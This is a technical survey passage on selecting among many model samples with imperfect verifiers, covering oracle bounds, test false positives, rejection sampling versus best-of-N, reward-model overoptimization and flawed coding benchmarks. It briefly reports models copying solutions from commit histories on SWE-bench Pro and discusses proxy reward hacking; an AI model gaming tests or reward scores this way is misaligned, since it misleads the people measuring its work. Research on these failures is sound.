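Few public datasets contain thousands of samples from models released in 2025 or 2026, so most work on long lists, including Iyengar's and Singh and Singh's, still uses the Llama 3 samples from 2024. The smaller Llama's majority vote on MATH recovered about 22% of the headroom, almost the same share as gpt-6-luna's on MMLU-Pro, but the benchmarks are too different for the similarity to mean much. The headroom was 22 points for gpt-6-luna and 71 for Llama, as one would expect when a stronger model gets more questions right on its first attempt.

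For software agents, Iyengar found no public release with more than about 25 graded attempts per issue by the same agent, so he treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, as 175 attempts at each issue. For 474 of the issues, at least one system succeeded, which gives an oracle score of 94.8%. Some of the other 26 may have faulty tests. Brown and colleagues found that on 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code.

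Iyengar also forecast the coverage of the whole pool from random subsets of 4 to 32 systems. A power law was off by 1.9 points on average, and a flexible distribution that allows for impossible issues was off by 2.2. The difference is not significant. A Beta fit was off by 3.8 points because it gave too little weight to issues that no system could solve. Forecasts from a few of the oldest systems were far too low because later systems were much stronger.

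Different generators tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much combining them raises the bound. In the MATH data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Dividing the samples between the two raised the bound by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

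## Code checked by incomplete tests: a ceiling below the oracle

Tests can pick out a correct program that appears only once among many samples, which a majority vote can't do. But tests check only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a user who draws programs until one passes may get a wrong one. Drawing more programs doesn't improve the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, later retitled *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that this puts a ceiling on accuracy below the oracle bound, however many programs are drawn.

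### The ceiling for a single problem

Suppose that a generator solves a problem with chance p, and that the tests have a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. The user draws programs one at a time and keeps the first that passes. On each draw, the chance of getting a right program that passes is pt, and the chance of getting a wrong one that passes is (1 − p)f. A failed draw changes nothing, because the next draw has the same chances. The accepted program is therefore right with probability

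pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

however many draws the user can afford. This probability is the precision of the tests on that generator's programs.

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is right by t/f, where t and f are the fractions of right and wrong programs that pass. If the tests accept every right program and 5% of wrong ones, the odds rise by a factor of 20. For a generator with p = 0.2, they rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 0.83. At p = 0.02, they rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of only 0.29.

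Iyengar gives the chance of obtaining a right program within N attempts as the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one program passes. The latter is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single program passes.

| Attempts | Oracle, p = 0.2 | Tests, p = 0.2 | Oracle, p = 0.02 | Tests, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
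| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

With ten attempts at the harder problem, the tests do almost as well as the oracle, so a small trial would barely reveal the ceiling. A stronger model that solved this problem 35% of the time would do better with one attempt than the weaker model would with any number of attempts.

Raising the ceiling on the harder problem to 0.9 would require a false positive rate of about 0.2% instead of 5%. A program that checks formal proofs has a false positive rate of essentially zero, so its ceiling is 1 even if it rejects some valid proofs; it just needs more attempts. When some wrong answers get through, rejecting right ones also lowers the ceiling. If the tests accepted only half of the right programs, the ceiling for p = 0.2 would fall from 0.83 to 0.71.

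### Weaker models and false positives

To measure the ceiling, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier. They graded the accepted programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They collected at least 50 programs per task from each model, and at least 200 on HumanEval. The models ranged from Vicuna 7B, a small open model, to GPT-4o.

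The lower a model's single-sample accuracy, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the fuller tests, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so they could not match it however many programs they sampled.

Some of the wrong programs made simple mistakes. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another was supposed to sort a list of number words but also dropped duplicates. The wrong programs were concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong. Better tests for those tasks alone would raise the ceiling considerably.

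### When a wrong program has a cost

The precision of the tests is constant for any one problem, but across a whole benchmark it drops as the number of attempts grows. Easy problems get an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The generator solves 58% of the tasks with probability 0.87 and the other 42% with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table follows from these values.

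| Attempt | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

With unlimited attempts, accuracy rises from 56% to about 72%, while the oracle's approaches 100%. The tests therefore recover at most about 36% of the possible gain.

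Suppose a right program earns one point, returning no program earns zero, and a wrong program loses one point, perhaps because someone has to find the bug later. The third attempt then lowers the expected score, so the best number of attempts is two. If a wrong program loses two points, the best number is one. If it loses more than about five, it is better not to use the generator at all.

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly by replaying 200 recorded programs per task in 1,000 random orders. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With smaller penalties, it varied more. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.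 It also has no evidence on how much harm a wrong program does in practice, which would be much greater for security software than for a throwaway script.

### Verifiers that give scores

When a verifier gives a score, the user has to choose a threshold for accepting answers. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F for every threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from near the origin, where almost no answers pass, to F = T = 1, where all of them do.

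Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this curve to analyse rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above the threshold. For a single question, the accuracy is the precision formula with T and F in place of t and f, and the average number of draws is

1 / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Each point on the curve therefore fixes both the accuracy and its cost, and nothing else about the verifier matters.

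As the threshold rises, T and F both shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. If that slope is m, the accuracy approaches

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

For pass-or-fail tests, the curve is a straight line from the origin to (f, t), with slope t/f, which gives the earlier ceiling. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 1.

Suppose two verifiers, A and B, filter answers from a generator with p = 0.2. At a moderate threshold, both accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which gives 50% accuracy and takes 3.1 draws on average. Verifier A can't distinguish right from wrong among the answers above that threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't improve its accuracy. At a stricter threshold, verifier B accepts 40% of right answers and only 2% of wrong ones, which gives 83% accuracy but takes 10.4 draws on average. If their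 curves are identical below the moderate threshold, no experiment with three draws or fewer could tell them apart.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Accuracy depends on the upper right of the curve at small budgets and on the part near the origin at large ones. Even if the curve is concave, meaning that higher scores always indicate a better chance of being right, accuracy that is still rising may level off immediately or climb to 100%.

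### Comparing rejection sampling with best-of-N

Best-of-N depends on the whole curve, because the highest score in a list can fall anywhere. Its accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)N ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF,

with the integral running from F = 0 to F = 1. The term in square brackets is the chance that a random answer scores below a given threshold. Raising it to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the other answers score below a particular wrong one, so the part after "1 −" is the chance that a wrong answer wins. With a perfect verifier, T is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage.

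If the curves for the two verifiers above are straight lines between the given points, best-of-2 is 30% accurate with A and 31% accurate with B. Rejection sampling with an average of two draws reaches 34% with either. It stops as soon as an answer scores well, so it can use more draws when the first answers score badly. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the curve is concave, and that both methods approach the same limit. The practical advantages of best-of-N are that it uses a fixed number of draws and can make them all at the same time.

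The theory also shows that when answers are simply right or wrong, more samples can make best-of-N worse only if the curve isn't concave, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be right than lower-scoring ones. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, whose accuracy fell after 400 candidates, must have had such a curve on some problems. The result doesn't cover chat answers with continuous quality grades.

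To test the formulas, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions from Qwen3 and Llama models, and had other models score each answer from 0 to 10. The predicted accuracies closely matched the measured ones. On one question, different verifiers had almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples, but diverged with more.

They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small budgets, but a gap opened as the budget grew. A team that chose the smaller verifier after a small-budget trial would have missed this difference.

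Success can still be forecast, because a trial can measure a verifier's error rates as well as its accuracy. Iyengar estimated these rates using between 8 and 64 programs per CodeContests problem, then used them to forecast success with up to 8,192 programs. His forecasts were off by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for a power law fitted to accuracy alone. When he instead chose the highest-scoring attempt by a software agent, his method did worse than the power law (3.3 points against 1.6), because its forecast depended heavily on the few highest scores.

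### Error rates that change with the generator

Iyengar also repeated the comparison of models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and added CodeContests. He found that the false positive rate rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. He calls this a replication, but his false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

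Both results can hold at once. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. About 3% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept only 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to catch because they more often involve an unusual input than a basic misunderstanding. The false positive rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes, including through training against the verifier.

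For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the threshold can remove this effect. At a fixed threshold on MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did.

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. With one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, discarding patches that a language model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced an agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent couldn't try again when the verifier rejected a correct patch. Stricter thresholds became worthwhile once the agent had about four attempts.

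### Asking more judges

If a verifier's mistakes were independent, asking it several times and taking a majority vote would remove most of them. But different judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of them.

A vote raises the ceiling only if it reduces the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each convince three quarters of the judges, and the other 40% each convince one in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all the convincing ones and rejects the rest. If the judges agree about every right answer and accept 90% of them, voting lowers the ceiling for p = 0.4 from 0.56 to 0.50.

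On MATH-500, using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The average ceiling barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judgements reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of right ones by 7%. Accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. Whether extra judgements are worth the compute thus depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, which can be measured on a small set of labelled answers.

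### When the benchmark's own grader is wrong

An oracle bound also depends on a grader, which is often another set of tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues built HumanEval+ in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) by having a language model write new test inputs and a program vary them. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, this expanded the benchmark 81-fold. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the new tests reduced measured coverage by up to 15% across 14 models.

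Loose tests inflate the bound more as the number of samples grows. If a generator can never solve a problem but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs, measured coverage is 63% with 100 samples and almost 100% with 1,000. A selector that uses the same tests as the grader will also appear to reach the oracle bound exactly. Stroebl and colleagues note that grading programs with the original tests would have hidden the gaps they found.

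Fuller tests can also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks where the fuller tests rejected every program, from any model, that had passed the original tests. The main cause was a fault in how the grader compared large numbers. Including those tasks would have made the ceilings look too low.

Over-strict tests lower the oracle bound, but they can lower the baseline even more and so exaggerate the headroom. Suppose a generator writes a correct program half the time, but the tests accept only one in five correct programs, depending on a detail the task doesn't specify. The measured baseline is 10%, and the oracle bound with 20 samples is 88%. Because the task doesn't indicate which correct programs the tests accept, a verifier that always recognised a correct program would score only 20% and would appear to have recovered just 13% of the headroom.

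Tests like these are common in benchmarks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

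Problems with these faults can usually still be passed. All but 26 of the 500 problems had a passing solution from at least one system in Iyengar's pool, so at least 56 of the 82 faulty ones did. Some systems may have matched the unstated requirement by chance. Others may have seen the solution in training, since OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated. Either way, a selector that judges only whether a patch is correct probably can't close the whole gap between a single system and the pool's oracle score.

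OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, and reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copying raises measured scores and over-strict tests lower them, so the 30% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether an oracle score on this benchmark is too high or too low.

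## Chat answers chosen by a reward model: gains that rise and then fall

Researchers can grade a program with tests, even faulty ones, but a request for advice has no answer key, so the true grade has to come from someone's judgement. People could rate every candidate, and oracle selection would then return the one they rate highest. But a thousand candidates for each of a hundred prompts would take 100,000 ratings, and raters disagree. Researchers can instead use a large reward model in place of people. Its scores are consistent and take little effort to collect, so the oracle can be calculated exactly, though only for that model's preferences.

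### A gold model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) took the second approach. Its "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. A generator wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the reply it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, using proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. In ordinary practice, people supply the comparisons, and nobody can look up the true grade of every reply.

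One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a reply about potholes with a gold score of 0.55.

Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, but the gold model did not give the sponge the higher score. The experiment therefore measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model but not how far the gold model departs from people's preferences, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

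### How far selection moves the generator

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the selected answers differ from the generator's. Selection multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, and the divergence is the average natural logarithm of that factor over the selected answers. It is zero if selection changes nothing. If a rule always returns a random answer from the better half, each of those answers becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

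For best-of-N, let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), and since log u averages −1/n under this density, the result is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000.

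Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a generator has two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most double the better one's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in a list, as with long chat replies. The difference doesn't affect Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curves, because they used the formula to calculate divergence from n, so their divergence values are just the list length in another form.

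### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score under best-of-N closely follows

d(a − bd),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 and there are about 147 candidates. The table compares this curve with an oracle, assuming the gold scores for each prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

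| Candidates | d | Gain from the proxy's choice | Oracle's gain | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 54% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 3.24 | 29% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 4.27 | 15% |

The share of headroom falls from the first row onwards, long before the gain peaks, because the oracle keeps improving. The gain curve is quite flat near its peak. A list ten times too short loses about 11% of the peak gain, and one ten times too long loses about 6%.

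Gao and colleagues chose this formula using lists of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on lists of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

As the proxies grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold score declined less with larger proxies. If b fell from 0.25 to 0.2 in the example and a stayed the same, the peak would move from 147 candidates to about 1,400, and its height would rise from 1 to 1.25. More training data also raised the gold scores and weakened the decline, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

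Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's parameters so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following d(a − b log d). The rise and the fall both required far more divergence than with best-of-N, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of selection in both methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the results.

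### Errors that behave like noise

The simplest model of an imperfect reward model has no decline. Suppose that the quality of a generator's answers to a prompt and their scores are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve, with correlation r between them. The average quality of answers then rises linearly with their score. If quality has standard deviation σ, answers that score z standard deviations above the average score are, on average, rσz better than the average answer.

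Let m(N) be the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 2.51 for N = 100. The chosen answer's score is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-N gains rσm(N). An oracle that selects by quality itself gains σm(N). Best-of-N therefore achieves a fraction r of the oracle's gain at every N, and its gain keeps growing as N increases.

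The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, which was 0.27 for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge. The model therefore predicts a recovery of 27%. The actual recovery was 21%, and the many tied scores may explain some of the difference.

The gain in the proxy's score overstates the gain in quality. Gao and colleagues prove that if the score is quality plus an independent error, quality rises by an average of r² for each one-point rise in the score, where r is the correlation between score and quality. When the error varies as much as quality does, r² is 0.5 and r is 0.71. The true gain is then half the gain in score, but 71% of what an oracle would achieve.

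The same calculation applies when the oracle is a human rater. If two raters' scores for the same replies correlate at 0.5, choosing replies by one rater's scores yields only half as much gain on the other's scores as on the first's. Using the same ratings to select and grade replies would inflate the oracle's score, as it did with the reference translations.

The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so their proxies' errors can't have been simple noise of this kind. Best-of-N can get worse on a prompt as N grows only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. Adding answers can only raise the winning score, so if average quality never fell as the score rose, the chosen answer's average quality wouldn't fall either. Dorner and colleagues proved this condition for right-or-wrong answers, and this argument extends it to graded ones.

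Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that selection favored answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer replies are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, even in replies that are far too long.

### Win rates

Researchers often report how frequently a judge prefers the selected answer to a single new one from the same generator. For an oracle, this win rate is n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the new answer are independent draws, each equally likely to be the best, so the new answer wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when the generator can repeat answers, because ties lower the rate.

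The oracle wins 80% of the time with four candidates and 99% with a hundred, so win rate soon leaves little room for improvement. Win rate can also make a selector look better than it does when measured by quality. In the bell-curve model with r = 0.5, best-of-100 recovers half of the headroom in quality, but its win rate is roughly 83%, about two thirds of the way from a random pick's 50% to the oracle's 99%.

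### A few answers that fool the reward model

A reward model that scores almost every answer accurately can still choose badly from a long list. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining answer contains something that earns it a score of 10, whatever its quality. If the list includes such an answer, the model chooses it and gains nothing on average. Otherwise, it chooses the best answer, as the oracle would. The average gain from a list of N answers is therefore 0.999^N × m(N), where m(N) is the oracle's average gain.

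The gain is 1.52 with 10 candidates and 2.27 with 100, close to the oracle's 1.54 and 2.51. It drops to 1.19 with 1,000 candidates and to almost zero with 10,000. A test on ordinary pairs of answers would barely detect the problem, because the reward model puts only about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often than bell-curve errors do. Suppose a score is quality plus an independent error, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of answers above it then returns to the generator's ordinary average, because extreme scores come from extreme error far more often than from extreme quality.

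The result also holds for best-of-N. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the answers that would score higher. The runner-up's score rises without limit as N grows, so the gain shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality instead rises without limit as the threshold rises if quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails.

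Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred takes a divergence of only about 0.08. If that answer's score is enormous, the average score can rise a lot while the other 99% of answers stay the same.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 replies is also too small to reveal an error that occurs once in a million. They suggest that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on a reply's quality, rather than from heavy tails.

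One of their examples shows how this can happen even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average quality, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. About 5 answers in 1,000 are mediocre but score above 5, while only about 3 in 10 million have a true quality above 5. A selector that picks for the highest scores will therefore almost always choose a mediocre answer.

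### Why best-of-N magnifies errors

Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times more likely than under the generator, and it comes close to that limit for rare answers with the highest scores. A reward model's average error on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error on the selected ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this to analyse what any selection method can achieve when it can only draw answers, see their probabilities and score them.

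They measure the reward model's error as the average squared difference between its score and the true quality over the generator's ordinary answers. They also use "coverage" differently from its pass@k sense, to mean how likely the generator is to produce the answers one would like to get. The coverage coefficient C compares the generator with a target model that gives excellent answers. It is the target's probability of giving an answer divided by the generator's, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives one particular answer that the generator gives 1% of the time, C is 100.

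A large C makes selection harder. When C is 100, it takes about 100 draws to have a good chance of finding that answer, and selecting this strongly also gives errors on rare answers more influence. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of the target's average quality by at least a quarter of the square root of the product of C and the mean squared error. If C is 100 and the typical error is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.05, and drawing more samples cannot remove it.

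Best-of-N can match this limit if N is well chosen and the generator produces each of the target's answers reasonably often. It can fall short if the generator produces those answers often enough only on average and some are very rare. In either case, the results get worse if N is too large.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, subtracts a penalty for departing from the generator's distribution. The penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squares of the probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so making a rare answer thousands of times more likely incurs a very large penalty. Maximising the average score minus this penalty gives each answer that scores above a cutoff a weight proportional to how far it exceeds the cutoff, and gives all other answers zero weight. The method draws answers and randomly accepts or rejects them to match these weights. Drawing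 more samples brings its output closer to this fixed distribution instead of pushing it towards ever higher scores.

On GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, as Cobbe and colleagues had also found, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off.

### Selection rules designed not to degrade

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether the more complicated method is worth using. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the method in the earlier experiments, either by giving better results or by needing fewer samples. They also argue that average quality is the wrong target for chat, because preference data shows only which of two replies people prefer. They therefore analyse win rates and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders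 two ordinary answers.

On this measure, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. Its performance still declines when N is too large, because the possible loss from errors grows in proportion to N. To prevent this, they draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. With M = 100, for example, the method picks at random from the best 1% however many answers it draws. The possible loss then depends on M instead of N, so drawing more answers doesn't increase it, but someone still has to choose M.

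Soft best-of-N picks one of the N sampled answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(βs), where s is the answer's score. When β is zero, every answer is equally likely to be picked, and as β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as N grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches the one with the highest average score for its KL divergence, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. But that distribution is optimal only for the proxy's score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines overoptimization in a way that covers both methods, since raising either N or β too far can lower true quality.

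The earlier example, in which one answer in 1,000 scores 10 regardless of its quality, shows how these rules differ. The table gives the gain with a very long list and the best setting for each rule.

| Rule | Weight given to an answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | All on the highest score | 0 |
| Soft best-of-N | Grows exponentially with the score | 0.45 |
| χ² penalty | Grows in a straight line above a cutoff | 1.79 |
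| Random pick from the top N/M | Equal above a cutoff | 2.43 |

Ordinary best-of-N reaches 2.28 if it stops at about 130 candidates, which beats two of the three alternatives. The top-slice rule does best here because it counts an extremely high score no more than a good one. The ranking could change if the errors were smaller or more common.

Because a win rate depends only on ranks, it counts a dangerous reply and a slightly clumsy one as the same loss. A method optimal for win rates may therefore not be the best choice when a few bad replies could do serious harm. Average quality, which Huang and colleagues focus on, is a better measure in such cases, provided the quality scale reflects the harm.

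*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) first discards answers that occur too rarely among the candidates, then returns those with the highest scores among the rest. A wrong answer that appears only once can't be returned, however high its score. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier used score and frequency in the opposite order, by taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions.

Di and colleagues let the selector submit up to k answers and count only the best one. They prove that their method, Best-of-Majority, is optimal in the worst case and doesn't get worse with more samples, assuming there is a single best answer and the reward model scores it almost correctly. In their experiments on mathematics problems, it outperformed both voting and best-of-N. However, it discards right answers that are rarer than its cutoff, and these provide much of the possible gain when many answers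 are sampled. It also needs answers that recur, so it would have to group similar replies before it could work on chat.

### How much preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts.

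For each proxy, they recorded the gain at the best list length. This peak gain rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 1.02, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add only 0.79. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, but for the larger ones √(log M) fit significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse in every case. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with the exponential weighting used in soft best-of-N.

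Their explanation resembles the bell-curve model. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contains no evidence that any other answer is better than average. The largest possible gain is therefore the advantage of the best of those answers over the average, which grows like √(log M) if quality follows a bell curve. In this model, a longer list also stops helping once N reaches a value roughly proportional to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt.

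The model explains why gains level off but not why they fall. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so an answer unlike anything in the data gets an average score. Selecting by such a score can't lower expected quality. Real proxies sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores. Aouad and colleagues avoid most of the resulting harm by choosing the best list length afterwards, but they choose it using gold scores on the same 128 prompts that they report, which makes the peaks slightly too high. A team without a gold model would have to choose the list length from human ratings, and could end up further from the peak.

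## Weaver: combining weak verifiers to recover more of the headroom

A bad answer that one reward model scores highly may get a low score from another. Dozens of open reward models are now available, and almost any language model can act as a judge of whether an answer is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a selector called Weaver from 33 reward models and judges, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to shrink the generation-verification gap, the part of the headroom that a selector fails to recover.

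The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, which treats them all as equally reliable. But the success rates of Weaver's best and worst verifiers differed by about 30 percentage points. If three verifiers judge answers correctly 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them is right 83% of the time, which is worse than the first verifier alone.

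### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Weighting the verifiers by accuracy would solve this problem, but measuring accuracy normally takes many labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates it from how often the verifiers agree, using a technique called weak supervision.

Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example, the first and second agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. A verifier's margin is 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. If errors are independent, a pair's agreement rate minus its disagreement rate equals the product of the two margins. The three products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first verifier's margin. Its margin is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy 90%, calculated without any labeled answers.

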